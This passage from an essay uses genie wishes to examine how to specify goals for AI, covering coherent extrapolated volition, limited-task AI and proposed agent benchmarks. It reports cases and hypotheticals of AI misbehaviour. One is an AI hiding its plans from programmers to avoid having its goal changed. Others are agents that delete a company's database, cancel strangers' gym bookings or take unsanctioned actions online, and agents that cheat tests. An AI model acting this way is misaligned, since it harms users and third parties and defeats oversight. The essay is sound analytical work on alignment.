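The password lets the wisher judge the outcome after the event. Another commenter on the essay suggested consulting the wisher beforehand, by asking the genie to describe how it will grant the wish. If the description has the mother's body flying out of an exploding building, the wisher refuses and the genie tries again. If the description doesn't mention the mother, the wisher asks about her. The genie doesn't need to understand what people want, but it must answer honestly.

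The wisher doesn't have to understand every step. The commenter might not follow how a genie manipulates quantum energies, but could still object to throwing the mother out of the building at 100 miles an hour. Like the Turing test, in which a person judges a machine by talking to it, the proposal relies on people being better at asking questions as they go along than at writing a list beforehand that covers every situation.

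This particularly appeals to someone with one wish, because it restores the chance to try something and then fix it. The wish can require the genie to describe a plan, revise it as often as the wisher likes, and act only after the wisher clearly approves, so a bad draft does no harm.

A critic replied that people have almost no intuition about miracles, so a human judge would be about as reliable as a three-year-old told to stay away from a ledge. The commenter answered that ordinary actions have unforeseeable consequences too. A rescuer might open a door that, had it stayed closed, would have stopped an assassin's bullet ten years later. Nobody refuses to open doors for this reason, and a genie that isn't malicious adds no special risk of such accidents.

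This is a fair answer for pure coincidences, which are as likely to help as to harm, but a weaker one for consequences that follow from the plan itself. Another reader of the essay knew a group of young merchants who worked for several years to revive their shopping district. They got federal money, better lighting, landscaping and a beautiful fountain. Then their landlords all raised the rents, and the merchants had to move out. An honest genie could have told them about the rents, but only if they had asked.

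The wisher could tell the genie to mention anything they would object to, but then the genie has to know what they would object to. It could instead mention everything. For a plan that affects the whole world, even one line per person would be about eight billion lines, which would take about 250 years to read at one line a second without sleep. So the genie has to choose what to leave out, and if it doesn't know what matters to the wisher, it will leave out things that matter. The conversation reduces how much the genie needs to know about the wisher's values, but it still needs to know something about them.

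The Outcome Pump cannot describe its plans, so this wish needs a granter that can predict events and talk about them. Those abilities are much of what people mean by an AI. But the granter doesn't need goals of its own or the power to act before the wisher says yes, and it can be ignorant of much of human morality if the wisher asks good questions.

Wheatley (2017), in *Would this be a solution to the problem of literal-Genie omniscient AIs?*, suggests having the AI predict a person's reaction to its plans instead of discussing the plans with them. Wheatley's example is an AI with a perfect model of reality and no ethics, whose owner tells it to collect as many stamps as possible. For any task, the AI would score each plan by how well the person would have reacted if they had heard it when they gave the instruction.

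An advantage of judging plans by how the wisher would have reacted when they gave the instruction is that drugs, surgery and gunmen can't change that reaction afterwards. The machine can also consider any number of imaginary conversations without taking up anyone's time. However, a genie that picks the highest-scoring plan would look for whichever plan sounds best, which may not be the best plan. And Fred, at the moment he asks for box A, might react badly to hearing that he will get box B.

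Wheatley suggests teaching an AI what people approve of by having it make up stories, tell them to people, and learn which endings they consider happy. This could provide many judgements about situations that have never occurred. But whether an ending is happy depends on where the storyteller stops, and the merchants' story has a happy ending if it stops at the fountain.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

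Fred would welcome box B if he knew where the diamond was. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, applies this kind of correction to the whole of humanity. Yudkowsky describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. Each part of the definition corrects a different fault:

- With more knowledge, Fred asks for the right box.
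- With another week of thought, someone who wanted to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks sees a much simpler way.
- Fred has decided to kill Steve. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The Fred he wishes to be would be horrified, so his volition does not include the murder.
- People develop their values in company. Extrapolating each person as if they sat alone in a padded cell would leave out the influences that make people kinder.

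"Coherent" means that only wishes which reinforce one another should have much effect. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so this is not a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky also named three problems that arise when an answer depends on mood or circumstance. *Spread* is unpredictability in what someone would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

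Spread, muddle and distance make the procedure cautious. As they increase, instructions to do something should lose force much faster than instructions not to do something. If our vastly more advanced future selves would probably care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that is a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

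Yudkowsky meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", a procedure to start from. Its purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". The answer might be a better procedure, a constitution, or something that isn't an AI at all. So the starting definition only has to be good enough to ask the question, not perfect. Yudkowsky contrasted CEV, which could replace itself or shut down, with AI plans built on a few great moral principles, which had no way out if the principles were wrong.

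The same reasoning explains why CEV begins with everyone together instead of giving each person their own wish. A collective procedure can still result in individuals going their own way. If each person started with a separate wish, there would be no way to revise the rules under which the wishes interact, so a mistake in those rules would be permanent.

None of this guarantees a good result, and Yudkowsky described several ways it could fail. Humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Programmers could then try another definition, though Yudkowsky would allow them perhaps three attempts in all. A person with one wish gets no second attempt unless the wish provides for it, so the wish should at least tell the genie to leave the world alone if no coherent answer exists.

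Humanity might also agree on something terrible. If 80% of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky considered this a real possibility but refused to rule it out with a built-in list of rights, because that would put the programmers in charge and he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He would allow at most an off switch. His position is consistent, but a wisher who is sure that torture is wrong may reasonably prefer to say so in the wish and accept the blame for interfering.

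Two reasonable starting definitions of volition might also lead to different final procedures, each acceptable by its own standards. And a model of a person might be so detailed that it is a person, which would make the extrapolation itself a moral problem. Yudkowsky hoped that a rougher forecast would do, such as 99% confidence that a perfect extrapolation would find between 78% and 82% of people in favour of some proposal.

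Of these indirect wishes, CEV most plausibly needs an AI. Yudkowsky assumed that a generally intelligent AI would carry out the extrapolation, and thought writing the extrapolation as an ordinary program would be far beyond hopeless. The Outcome Pump's sensors register only what happens, and the wiser humanity that CEV consults never exists. The pump would therefore need a machine to work out that humanity's verdict. But working out a verdict is different from carrying it out. A genie that can predict people well enough can apply CEV to worlds directly, so the wisher can ask for the world CEV would choose.

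CEV is supposed to keep options open and wait when humanity's course is still unpredictable because people have not yet made some important decision. This feature is harder to fit into a direct wish. A genie could deliver a world with those options still open, but the wisher would have no wish left by the time people decided. People would then have to act on the decision with whatever powers that world had given them.

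## When asking for an AI is the better wish

One reason to ask for an AI is that it would still be there to act on such a decision when people made it. Another is that the genie may be too weak to produce a good world itself. A third is that people could inspect an AI before anyone switched it on. Each reason supports the AI wish only if a direct wish could not include the same benefit.

### A pump that breaks too soon

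The Outcome Pump breaks when a request is too improbable. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses a similar possibility for time travel. In one theory, events must form a history that does not contradict itself, and a computer in a time loop could exploit this to solve extremely hard problems. The philosopher Tim Maudlin suggested to Aaronson that there might always be another way to avoid a contradiction, such as an asteroid hitting the computer. Engineers can ordinarily make a computer's chance of failure negligible, but "mysterious computer failures" might become normal if there were no likelier way to avoid a contradiction.

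A wisher with a weak pump might therefore look for a more probable outcome to request, such as one friendly AI in a laboratory. A good world is at least as likely as a good world reached through a friendly AI, so probability alone cannot favour the AI. But the AI can be the better wish if the pump has to run longer for a good world. Suppose the pump has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking each day. Its sensors could confirm by tomorrow that a laboratory contains a friendly AI, but they might need 50 years to confirm that the world had gone well. The pump breaks in about 1.8% of runs that long. Suppose also that each outcome has an ordinary probability of 1 in 100,000, and that a friendly AI has a 0.81 chance of keeping its goals and finishing its work.

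| Request | Good world | Friendly AI that fails | Unfriendly AI | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good world, confirmed after 50 years | under 0.1% | none | none | over 99.9% |
| A friendly AI, confirmed tomorrow by a perfect test | 74% | 17% | none | 9% |
| A friendly AI, confirmed tomorrow by a leaky test | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If the test is perfect, asking for an AI is a much better wish, because sensors can confirm the AI early and it then makes a good world likely. A cure or a treaty might also serve as an early sign, so the wisher should choose whichever sign best predicts a good world.

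The leaky test from the earlier example passes about a thousand unfriendly AIs for every friendly one. With that test, the AI wish is about as unlikely to succeed as the direct wish, and its failures are much worse. A breakdown leaves the world as it was, whereas the leaky test nearly always delivers an unfriendly AI. The table assumes sensors that recognise a good world perfectly, but real sensors would give the direct wish false positives too.

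A correct AI may also be too improbable for the pump to produce. If the pump had to find an AI's goals by random guessing, a one-in-a-million chance of breakdown would limit it to about 20 correct yes-or-no answers, because 20 such answers have about a million combinations. Yudkowsky's illustrative figure for human values was 13,333 such answers. The pump therefore needs people who are already close to success. If a laboratory has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a friendly AI tomorrow, the pump can raise that to about 99%.

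### A genie that supplies only objects or information

Some genies might deliver any object or document but change nothing else in the world. An AI is an unusually good thing to request from such a genie because it can act once someone runs it, whereas a written plan for a better world depends on people to carry it out.

A direct wish can often include this benefit. The wisher can ask for "whatever you can supply that would lead to the best world". The genie will then supply an AI if that is the best thing it can supply, or something else, such as a vaccine recipe, if that would do more good. Like the wish for a friendly AI, this wish still needs a description of the best world.

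This only works if the genie can predict what its gifts would lead to. A genie that builds whatever is in a blueprint, without knowing the consequences, could not choose between an AI and a vaccine. It also could not choose a friendly AI, so the wisher would have to provide the design. Wishing for an AI is then right for someone who has a trustworthy design but cannot afford to build it, or who can point to a tested AI that already exists, such as "the AI in that room".

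### Events nobody foresaw

A direct wish is fixed once spoken, while an AI can keep making decisions. Contracts have a similar problem. An AI's reward function, the rule that scores what it does, can differ from what people value, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this gap to the one between a contract and what its parties wanted. Contracts are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, but people get by because courts, customs and other structures outside the contract help to fill the gaps.

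A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay on wishes similarly said that first-year law students learn that every clear rule has cases it doesn't fit or in which it gives a bad result, so judges need some discretion. On this view, a direct wish is like a statute with no judge, and an AI would fill the judge's role. Someone replied that people would disagree about which results were bad. Another thought that fixing bad laws was the legislature's job, because people should be able to know the law in advance.

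An AI's discretion, like a judge's, is only as good as its standards, and an AI's standards also come from a specification. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that a complete contract with an AI would have to match its behaviour to people's objectives in every possible state of the world, which is not feasible. A wisher who asks for an AI therefore has two incomplete contracts, one with the genie and one with the AI.

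According to *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard*, a designer who wants an AI to know the state of the world economy can give it good reasoning and some basic knowledge, and let it work out the rest. This does not make the AI value any particular state of the economy. So an AI can make up for the wisher's ignorance of future events, but not for a failure to say what would count as a good response to them.

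Someone needs to respond to later dangers only if the genie's power doesn't reach far enough into the future to prevent them. A genie that settles the whole course of events can choose one in which no asteroid hits the Earth, even if the wisher never thought of asteroids, but a genie that arranges the world once and then leaves cannot. If each decade afterwards brings a 10% risk of ruin, the world has only a 0.35 chance of lasting a century. A friendly AI that cut the risk to 1% per decade would raise this chance to 0.90, or to about 0.66 after allowing for the earlier estimate of a 0.73 chance that the AI succeeds.

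The wisher could instead use the direct wish to ask for a world able to sustain itself, with healthy institutions, plenty of spare resources and people who can recognise and correct mistakes. If this cut the risk to 4% a decade, the chance of lasting a century would also be about 0.66. The AI is the better choice only if such a world would have a lower chance than that.

A wisher who asks for a world that can still be corrected also has less need to know now what the best world would be. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, an essay on AI that does not improve itself explosively, describes coherent extrapolated volition as a stopgap that gives everyone a "Nice Place to Live" while they work out their goals. The wisher could ask for such a place directly.

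The wish would need careful wording. A highest-scoring genie that had to keep as many options open as possible might produce a world in which nobody chooses anything, because every choice closes some options. It would be safer to name the mistakes that people must remain able to undo, such as a bad constitution or a harmful technology. Even then, something would have to stop people from ruining the world before they have worked out their goals. If nothing but an AI could do that reliably, the genie can include one in the world.

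### Inspecting a design before anyone runs it

A wisher who asks for a finished world can't undo it. They can instead ask for the design of a friendly AI, or for the AI itself switched off, and let experts spend years examining it before deciding whether to use it. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports a related suggestion that anyone who would need to confine an AI's physical actions very strictly might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

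Suppose half the designs that fit the wording are good, and the inspectors reject 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 such wishes, people would switch on 45 good AIs and 10 bad ones, and would reject the other 45 designs. Like the die in the earlier example, inspection would mostly turn disasters into wasted wishes, cutting disasters from 50 to 10 while losing five good AIs.

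The wisher should not mention the inspection in the wish. If the wisher asks for "an AI that the inspectors will approve", the genie will discard the flawed designs they would have caught. Inspection is useful because the genie did not choose the design to pass it. The user of an Outcome Pump should therefore make sure the pump has stopped before the inspection begins.

A direct wish can include an inspection if the genie can describe its plan and wait for an answer. As the reading-group notes point out, this preview is most useful when the genie knows what to ask about but not what the answer will be.

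With a design, the inspectors can at least examine something the genie has not summarised, choose their own questions and bring in other people. It would still be hard to tell from a design what an AI would do decades later. Inspection is most valuable with a genie that can make things but cannot hold a conversation, because a direct wish then gives the wisher no chance to stop.

### An AI for one task at a time

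The wish could be for an AI that follows a series of human orders, each with a limited scope. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts this kind of AI with one that acts on everything people value, which Bostrom calls a *sovereign*. Bostrom calls the limited kind a genie, but this report calls it a "limited-task AI" to avoid confusion with the genie that grants the wish. If told to paint one car pink, a limited-task AI paints one car and stops, rather than covering the universe in pink cars to be more certain of a high score.

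Such an AI may need less specification for several reasons:

- A task ends. The AI needs instructions for a limited region of space and time, not for the whole future.
- The AI can ask its user about an unclear order, if it notices that the order is unclear.
- It needs only enough power for the task, so its makers can limit its abilities.
- The description of a safe result is narrower. An order to cure cancer still has to rule out killing the patients, which is difficult, but it may be much easier than describing everything of value.

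Side effects remain a problem because a task can affect anything. One proposal is for the AI to change as little as possible and report any large effects it expects, so the user can check them. The AI could then make someone a burrito without knowing how AI-made burritos would affect society in the long run. It might avoid some harmless effects and ask some needless questions, but it would not need a complete list of harms. But a careless definition of "little effect" would be dangerous, because the AI might rearrange the whole universe to minimise its measured effect.

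In the discussion under the Arbital page, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed how much safety this adds. He compared a limited-task AI with a modified version that usually predicts what its user would say instead of asking. He argued that the modified version would add new catastrophic failures only if it predicted wrongly, and that most wrong predictions would be harmless. Even a crude model of the user would be enough to predict that they would not order their own death. Asking every time, meanwhile, would involve humans in every medium-term and long-term decision. The human work could grow exponentially if those decisions required help from other AIs that also needed human decisions.

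The other participant feared that the AI, in searching for good plans, would find one that would kill the user and that the user would approve by mistake. They thought an AI acting on all of human values would probably be much harder to build safely. But they allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything specified at all, in which case limiting the task would make the problem only slightly easier.

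This last calculation changes if a genie reliably makes whatever AI the wisher describes, because the genie then ensures that the AI follows its specification. The wisher still has to write the description, which is the part that limiting the task helps most.

It also makes trial and error possible again. Suppose creating a good world would take 20 orders, each with a 10% chance of a mistake, and the user can repair nine mistakes out of ten. The chance of getting through all 20 without an irreparable mistake is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the wisher also has a 0.9 chance of describing the AI itself correctly, the combined chance of a good enough specification is 0.74. This is above the earlier break-even figure of 0.69, so the AI wish is slightly better. If the user could repair only four mistakes out of five, the combined chance would drop to 0.60 and the direct wish would be better.

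A direct wish cannot easily provide this benefit. The wisher can ask for one limited result, such as an end to malaria, but not for 20 results with a chance to look at the world after each. To get that, the wisher would have to ask for something that will take further orders.

The drawback of a limited-task AI is that somebody gives it orders. Its user may be tempted to misuse it for as long as it works, whereas with an AI that acts on its own, the temptation is mainly for its makers while they are building it. A reader of the notes on *Superintelligence* imagined a narcissistic, aggressive man in charge of a limited-task AI, and concluded that an AI should be able to refuse some commands, such as an order to commit genocide. But every rule about what to refuse brings back some of the values that the limited task was meant to leave out. The wisher could instead require several people to approve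 each order, as with the launch of a nuclear weapon. This protects against one bad user, but not against a group that agrees on something terrible.

It would also be slow. An AI that checks in once a day might lose little time, but one that waits for its user to understand every decision could fall behind rivals that act on their own. The 20 orders are therefore most attractive when no rival AI is close and most mistakes can be undone.

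### Asking to know something first

The wisher could also ask for information instead of a world or an AI. One commenter in the 2012 thread wanted to know what went wrong with a first wish, but that helps only someone who has another wish. People can act on information about the world without a genie.

A wish for information tends to fail less badly than a wish for a new world. On the scale used earlier, the present world scores 40, a flourishing one 100 and extinction 0. The direct wish had a 0.45 chance of success, so if every failure means extinction, its expected score is 45. Information that let people raise the world's score from 40 to 50 would be better than the direct wish, and useless information would leave the score at 40. But with a 0.6 chance of getting the specification right, the direct wish would score 54 and be the better choice.

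Information can do harm too. The old man in the tale learned who he was and then used a wish to undo it. An accurate answer could also include instructions for a weapon, or be so long that readers miss the important part.

The best questions have answers that people can check. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson describes "anthropic computing", a thought experiment that works much like the Outcome Pump. A computer guesses the solution to a logic puzzle at random, and the user dies if the guess is wrong, so any user who survives will see a correct solution. In case the puzzle has no solution, Aaronson adds a tiny chance that the computer does nothing.

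A puzzle with 20 yes-or-no unknowns has about a million possible answers, and the chance of doing nothing would be about one in a trillion. If even one answer is correct, the user is about a million times more likely to see it than to see nothing happen. Seeing nothing happen is therefore strong evidence that the puzzle has no solution. Likewise, a breakdown of the Outcome Pump suggests that the requested outcome was less likely than the breakdown.

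Both machines depend on a reliable check. A laboratory can test a vaccine recipe, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. Nobody has a similar test for answers to "How should the world be?" A computer could check a proof that an AI is friendly, but only against a formal definition of "friendly", which somebody would still have to write.

It is simpler to ask the genie a single question directly, but someone with many questions might ask for an AI that only answers them, which Arbital and Bostrom call an *oracle*. In an older passage quoted in the reading-group notes, Yudkowsky argues that even this kind of AI needs goals to decide how to think, what to learn and which answer to give.

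### How to decide

The choice depends mainly on what the genie can do and understand. The wisher can go through these cases in order and stop at the first that applies.

1. **The genie already shares the wisher's values.** No particular wish is needed, and the wisher can leave the choice to the genie.
2. **It can bring about the whole outcome, for as long as matters, and can follow a pointer such as "what I would want on reflection".** Make the direct wish.
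3. **It can bring about the whole outcome but needs everything written out.** Ask for a limited-task AI if most mistakes will be repairable and the wisher can describe such an AI. Otherwise make a modest direct wish that leaves people able to correct it.
4. **It cannot bring about the whole outcome but can predict what its gifts would lead to.** Ask for whatever it can supply that would lead to the best world, whether or not that is an AI.
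5. **It can only make or fetch things.** Ask for an AI if there is already a trustworthy one to point to or a trustworthy design to build. Have it delivered switched off.
6. **None of these applies.** Ask for information that people can check and use themselves.

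## Whether AI systems grasp and follow what a request means

Several of these choices depend on whether the genie interprets a phrase such as "what I would want on reflection" as the wisher intends. People now make requests in ordinary English to *language models*, programs that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. An *agent* is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or control of a computer, that let it act on a request. Agents provide the closest available evidence, although they are far weaker than a genie and their users can usually correct them.

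A request can fail because the granter doesn't understand it, or understands it but does something else. A taxi driver who doesn't speak the passenger's language may go to the wrong hotel, while one who understands may take a long route to increase the fare. A dictionary would help only with the language problem.

### Knowing what someone wants without wanting it

In 2013, Rob Bensinger, who later joined Yudkowsky's organisation, responded to a common argument that AI would be safe. According to this argument, an AI is too stupid to be dangerous if it can't tell making people happy from putting them all on a drip of pleasure drugs. Any AI clever enough to be dangerous would know what its makers mean by "Be friendly", so they would only have to say it.

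Bensinger replied that the genie knows but doesn't care, meaning that an AI can understand what people want while pursuing a different goal. A research agenda from Yudkowsky's organisation, quoted in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), compares this to evolution. People have learnt that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraception.

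The makers might instead tell the AI to adopt friendly goals as soon as it understands what friendliness is. But they have to put this instruction into an early version that doesn't yet understand friendliness. That version needs a criterion for recognising friendly goals, and the makers can only write one with the understanding they have at the time. If the criterion is slightly wrong, the AI will still use its growing intelligence to meet it. It will eventually be able to predict that its makers would be horrified, but its goal will give it no reason to stop.

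Better understanding can even make matters worse. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky told a story about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. At first it does so by making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it asks whether it can inject people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then thinks of altering people's brains to make their own opiates. By now it understands the programmers well enough to know that they would change its goal if they found out, so it behaves in ways that reassure them.

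This shows that a system can understand people and still fail to do what they want, but not how often that will happen, which depends on how people build the system. Bensinger's essay describes programmers writing a goal by hand and installing it. He has since said that some of the essay's points seem false or confusing, including the idea that anyone could write out a utility function for a general AI.

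### What GPT-4 changed, according to Barnett

Barnett wrote his essay a few months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. It concerns what he calls *value identification*, a task that falls between understanding human values and caring about them. The task is to have a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI's understanding of human values isn't enough, because the AI might lie or say nothing when people ask about them.

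Barnett argued that Yudkowsky's organisation had expected this task to be hard. Nate Soares, a researcher there, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" for fictional AI.

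GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett concluded that GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate solution, meaning one about as good as a human. He therefore thought that Yudkowsky and his colleagues should consider AI safety somewhat easier than they had before. He also predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

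Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under Barnett's essay that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a person would approve of. He said the hard part was getting values into an AI's preferences, and that their complexity made this harder because more had to go in correctly. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said the same about prediction, and that his argument was about having a usable function.

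Another participant summed up Barnett's point as the claim that complex values no longer require a long message, because a few lines of code can now tell a program to ask GPT what is good. A critic replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks it makes AI safe. Barnett's defenders called the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would be much slower than the AI and couldn't take in everything relevant to its decisions, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and use the same information.

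The defenders are probably right that the advice would be good, but the critic questions whether the AI would follow it. A genie that reliably applies whatever standard the wish names would remove this obstacle. The wish could then name a language model's verdict as the standard, much as the genie described earlier adopts a random person's moral code. The model would still misjudge some worlds, and a genie that seeks the highest-scoring world would probably find the ones the model overrated most.

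The two sides also mean different things by "human values". A language model can report roughly what people say they value now, which is the standard Barnett used. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and nobody can check a model's answers against that. Barnett treats it as an ideal, not the minimum needed to avoid extinction. He cites a later essay in which Yudkowsky counts even an AI that merely doesn't kill everyone as a success, though someone with a single wish would presumably want more than that.

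### Whether good behaviour shows good goals

A year later, Barnett put more weight on behaviour. He wrote that around 2015, many people expected a general AI to pursue any goal it was given to a rigid extreme. Language models usually carry out instructions as the user intends, so he thought this worry was misguided when applied to them.

A participant in the same discussion asked what justifies saying that a model only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. If developers can change how a model behaves by training it, its behaviour is some evidence about its motives. Anyone who calls that behaviour mere prediction ought to say what they would expect to see if the model did care.

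One reply accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but said it was still an open question whether a powerful AI would do so robustly. The AI would need to have no competing aims, apply what it had learnt correctly in new situations, and keep behaving well when it pursued its goals much harder. The writer said they would change their mind if they saw a language model that nobody could talk out of its safeguards, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs. This is a fair test because good behaviour in ordinary use is little evidence of how a model will behave under pressure.

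Bostrom had warned in *Superintelligence* that AI might look safer as it became more intelligent, until it was strong enough to behave differently. If so, optimists and pessimists would both expect good behaviour from today's systems. Suppose someone gives even odds to "good behaviour will last" and "it will fail at higher capability", and thinks the behaviour seen so far had a probability of 0.95 if the optimists are right and 0.70 if the pessimists are. Their confidence in the optimistic view should then rise from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. Barnett argued only that there should be a real change, and this is one, but it would not justify staking the world on a single request.

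Another participant thought the rise of deep learning, in which a network learns from data in ways that even its designers find hard to follow, was very bad news for safety. The same person saw slight good news in language models, because sentences that people can read might become an essential part of an AI's thinking. People could then check whether a system had understood a request and was acting on it, instead of inferring both from the result.

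### What the essay on wishes claimed

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his essay on wishes, saying that people were citing it as proof that he and his organisation had once thought it would be very difficult to get a superintelligence to understand or predict human values. He called this account of their views obviously false. The essay's central example is not an AI, and he said he would have used one if the essay were about what AIs can't do. The essay was about how long a message is needed to specify a wish, which matters to a larger argument about AI because it affects how much has to go into what an AI wants.

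One reviewer of Barnett's essay found it implausible to deny that the story is an AI parable. The reviewer thought it natural to read a story about genies as a story about AI, and thought that anyone's claim about what the essay said needs support from its text. This is reasonable as literary criticism, and the essay does compare a wish to programming a chess machine. But the Outcome Pump fails in the burning building because it has no understanding at all, so the story can't show that an intelligent AI would lack understanding too. The note is right on that narrower point, and Barnett never argued otherwise.

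The note also leaves room for Barnett's argument, because the length of a message depends on what its recipient already knows. A participant in the discussion suggested measuring how complex a goal is relative to the AI's existing model of the world:

bits the wish must supply ≈ bits needed to pick out the right goal from those the genie can already represent

Yudkowsky used 13,333 bits as an example figure for the information in human values. The Outcome Pump can represent none of that information, so its user has to supply all of it. Suppose another genie has read everything people have written and can represent a million possible goals, one of which is what the wisher would want on reflection. Picking one goal out of a million takes about 20 bits, which a short phrase can provide.

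A short phrase may select the wrong goal, because some of the other 999,999 are very similar to the intended one. They might include doing what the wisher would say they wanted, what would stop the wisher from complaining, or what most people in the wisher's country would approve of. These all lead to much the same behaviour when the request is for coffee, so the mistake might appear only when the genie had enough power to satisfy one goal at the expense of the others.

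### Agents that complete the task and miss the point

AI agents have given people many more chances to see whether a system acts on what they mean. *AIs as Modern Genies*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, describes two cases from 2026. In April, an agent doing a routine job at a company ran into a problem and, in trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and all its backups. In a case reported in August, an agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

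The gym agent acted much like a genie. It got the user the place they had asked for by taking one from somebody else, which the user presumably never thought to rule out. Barnett's prediction about the cauldron doesn't fit this case well, since the agent did what the broom did on a smaller scale. But he was describing what models usually do, and a few striking stories can't show that, because nobody reports the gym bookings that go smoothly.

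To learn how often agents go wrong, researchers need to count failures in a known number of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times and found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 runs, as quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026).

The Chinese company Moonshot warned that its latest model might show "excessive proactiveness" and make unexpected decisions for its user, according to Schneier and Raghavan's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (July 2026). OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, asks them to look for the intention behind a request and act on it within the company's rules. This is a form of indirect specification, because the model is meant to treat an instruction as evidence of what the person wants. The Model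 Spec describes an aim, which models may or may not achieve.

Schneier (2026), in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, objects to headlines about AI "going rogue", because the phrase shifts responsibility away from the people who gave the instructions, who often work for the AI companies. He prefers "genie behaviour". That term also avoids assuming a motive, whereas "going rogue" suggests that an agent understood its instructions and rebelled, which a deleted database alone doesn't show.

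### A proposed genie coefficient

*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, published by Schneier and Raghavan in July 2026, proposes a score for how far an AI's actions depart from its user's request. The name plays on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Schneier and Raghavan argue that more careful instructions won't close the gap, because ordinary language always leaves something out. In an example they borrow from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, but the water is in the cells of an eggplant.

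Their proposal covers two kinds of failure:

- A *Dionysus* failure, after the god who granted King Midas's wish, gives the user something that fits the words but isn't what they wanted. An agent asked for coffee buys a coffee plantation.
- A *golem* failure, after the clay guardian of Prague, gives the user what they wanted but does damage along the way. An agent asked for a concert ticket poses as millions of buyers and crowds everyone else out of the queue.

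A single botched task can involve both. Plain errors, such as supplying the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, don't count. Neither do cases where an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. The standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, so people have to judge the results.

Each test would contain a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject. The agent would work in a closed copy of a real system, with tools it could misuse, and some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. Testers could make the same request in several situations that call for different responses. They would score the two kinds of failure separately and together, judge an agent by its worst behaviour, and give more weight to failures that do more harm. They would count how much work the agent finished, because an agent that always refused would otherwise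 get a perfect score.

The essay gives no formula, but an invented example shows why the weights matter. Three agents each receive 1,000 tasks. A minor failure does 1 unit of harm and a serious one does 100.

| Agent | Tasks done properly | Genie failures | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 950 | 50 minor | 50 |
| Ruthless | 998 | 2 serious | 200 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | none | 0 |

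The ruthless agent has far fewer failures than the careless one, but its failures do more harm overall. For a wish about the whole world, the harm from a single failure could outweigh everything else in the table.

The genie coefficient is a proposal and has no results yet. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge that researchers already have tests for related problems, such as coding agents that cheat, but say that nothing yet ties these together. They expect agents to improve once companies compete on a published score. A reader of their July essay on agents going rogue found it ironic that the remedy for systems that pursue their goals too aggressively is to give companies a goal to pursue aggressively. The reader added that people can choose one benchmark much more carefully than the many requests that agents receive every day.

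The coefficient would measure behaviour, so it would not by itself distinguish misunderstanding from indifference. Buying a plantation looks like misunderstanding, but an agent might cancel strangers' gym reservations either because it doesn't know that people would object or because its training never gave it a reason not to. Testers could describe the same action to the model in a separate conversation and ask whether a reasonable person would accept it. If the model answers no but still takes the action as an agent, the problem is probably not misunderstanding.

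EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a newsletter article, argues that Schneier and Raghavan measure the wrong thing. Schneier and Raghavan mention that the programmer Simon Willison asked an agent to find the cause of a stray scroll bar. The agent opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tools, set up a local web server and found the bug. The article asks why the agent had permission to do all this. It suggests telling the agent to find the cause and propose the smallest reasonable fix. The agent might then offer to change three lines on one page or alter a component that eleven pages use, and the human would choose before the agent changed anything.

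On this view, a benchmark should count how often an agent exceeds its authority in an important way without asking. This is a good standard for work that someone can supervise, and it catches dangerous actions before they do harm. But the article concedes that it is hard to separate harmless decisions from those that need approval. To do this well, an agent must already have a good idea of what matters to its user, so whether it understands the user is still in question. The article is also a little unfair in saying that Schneier and Raghavan rely only on clear instructions and aligned models, since they propose testing each model under different limits on its autonomy to find out which limits companies should require.

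### From many requests to one wish

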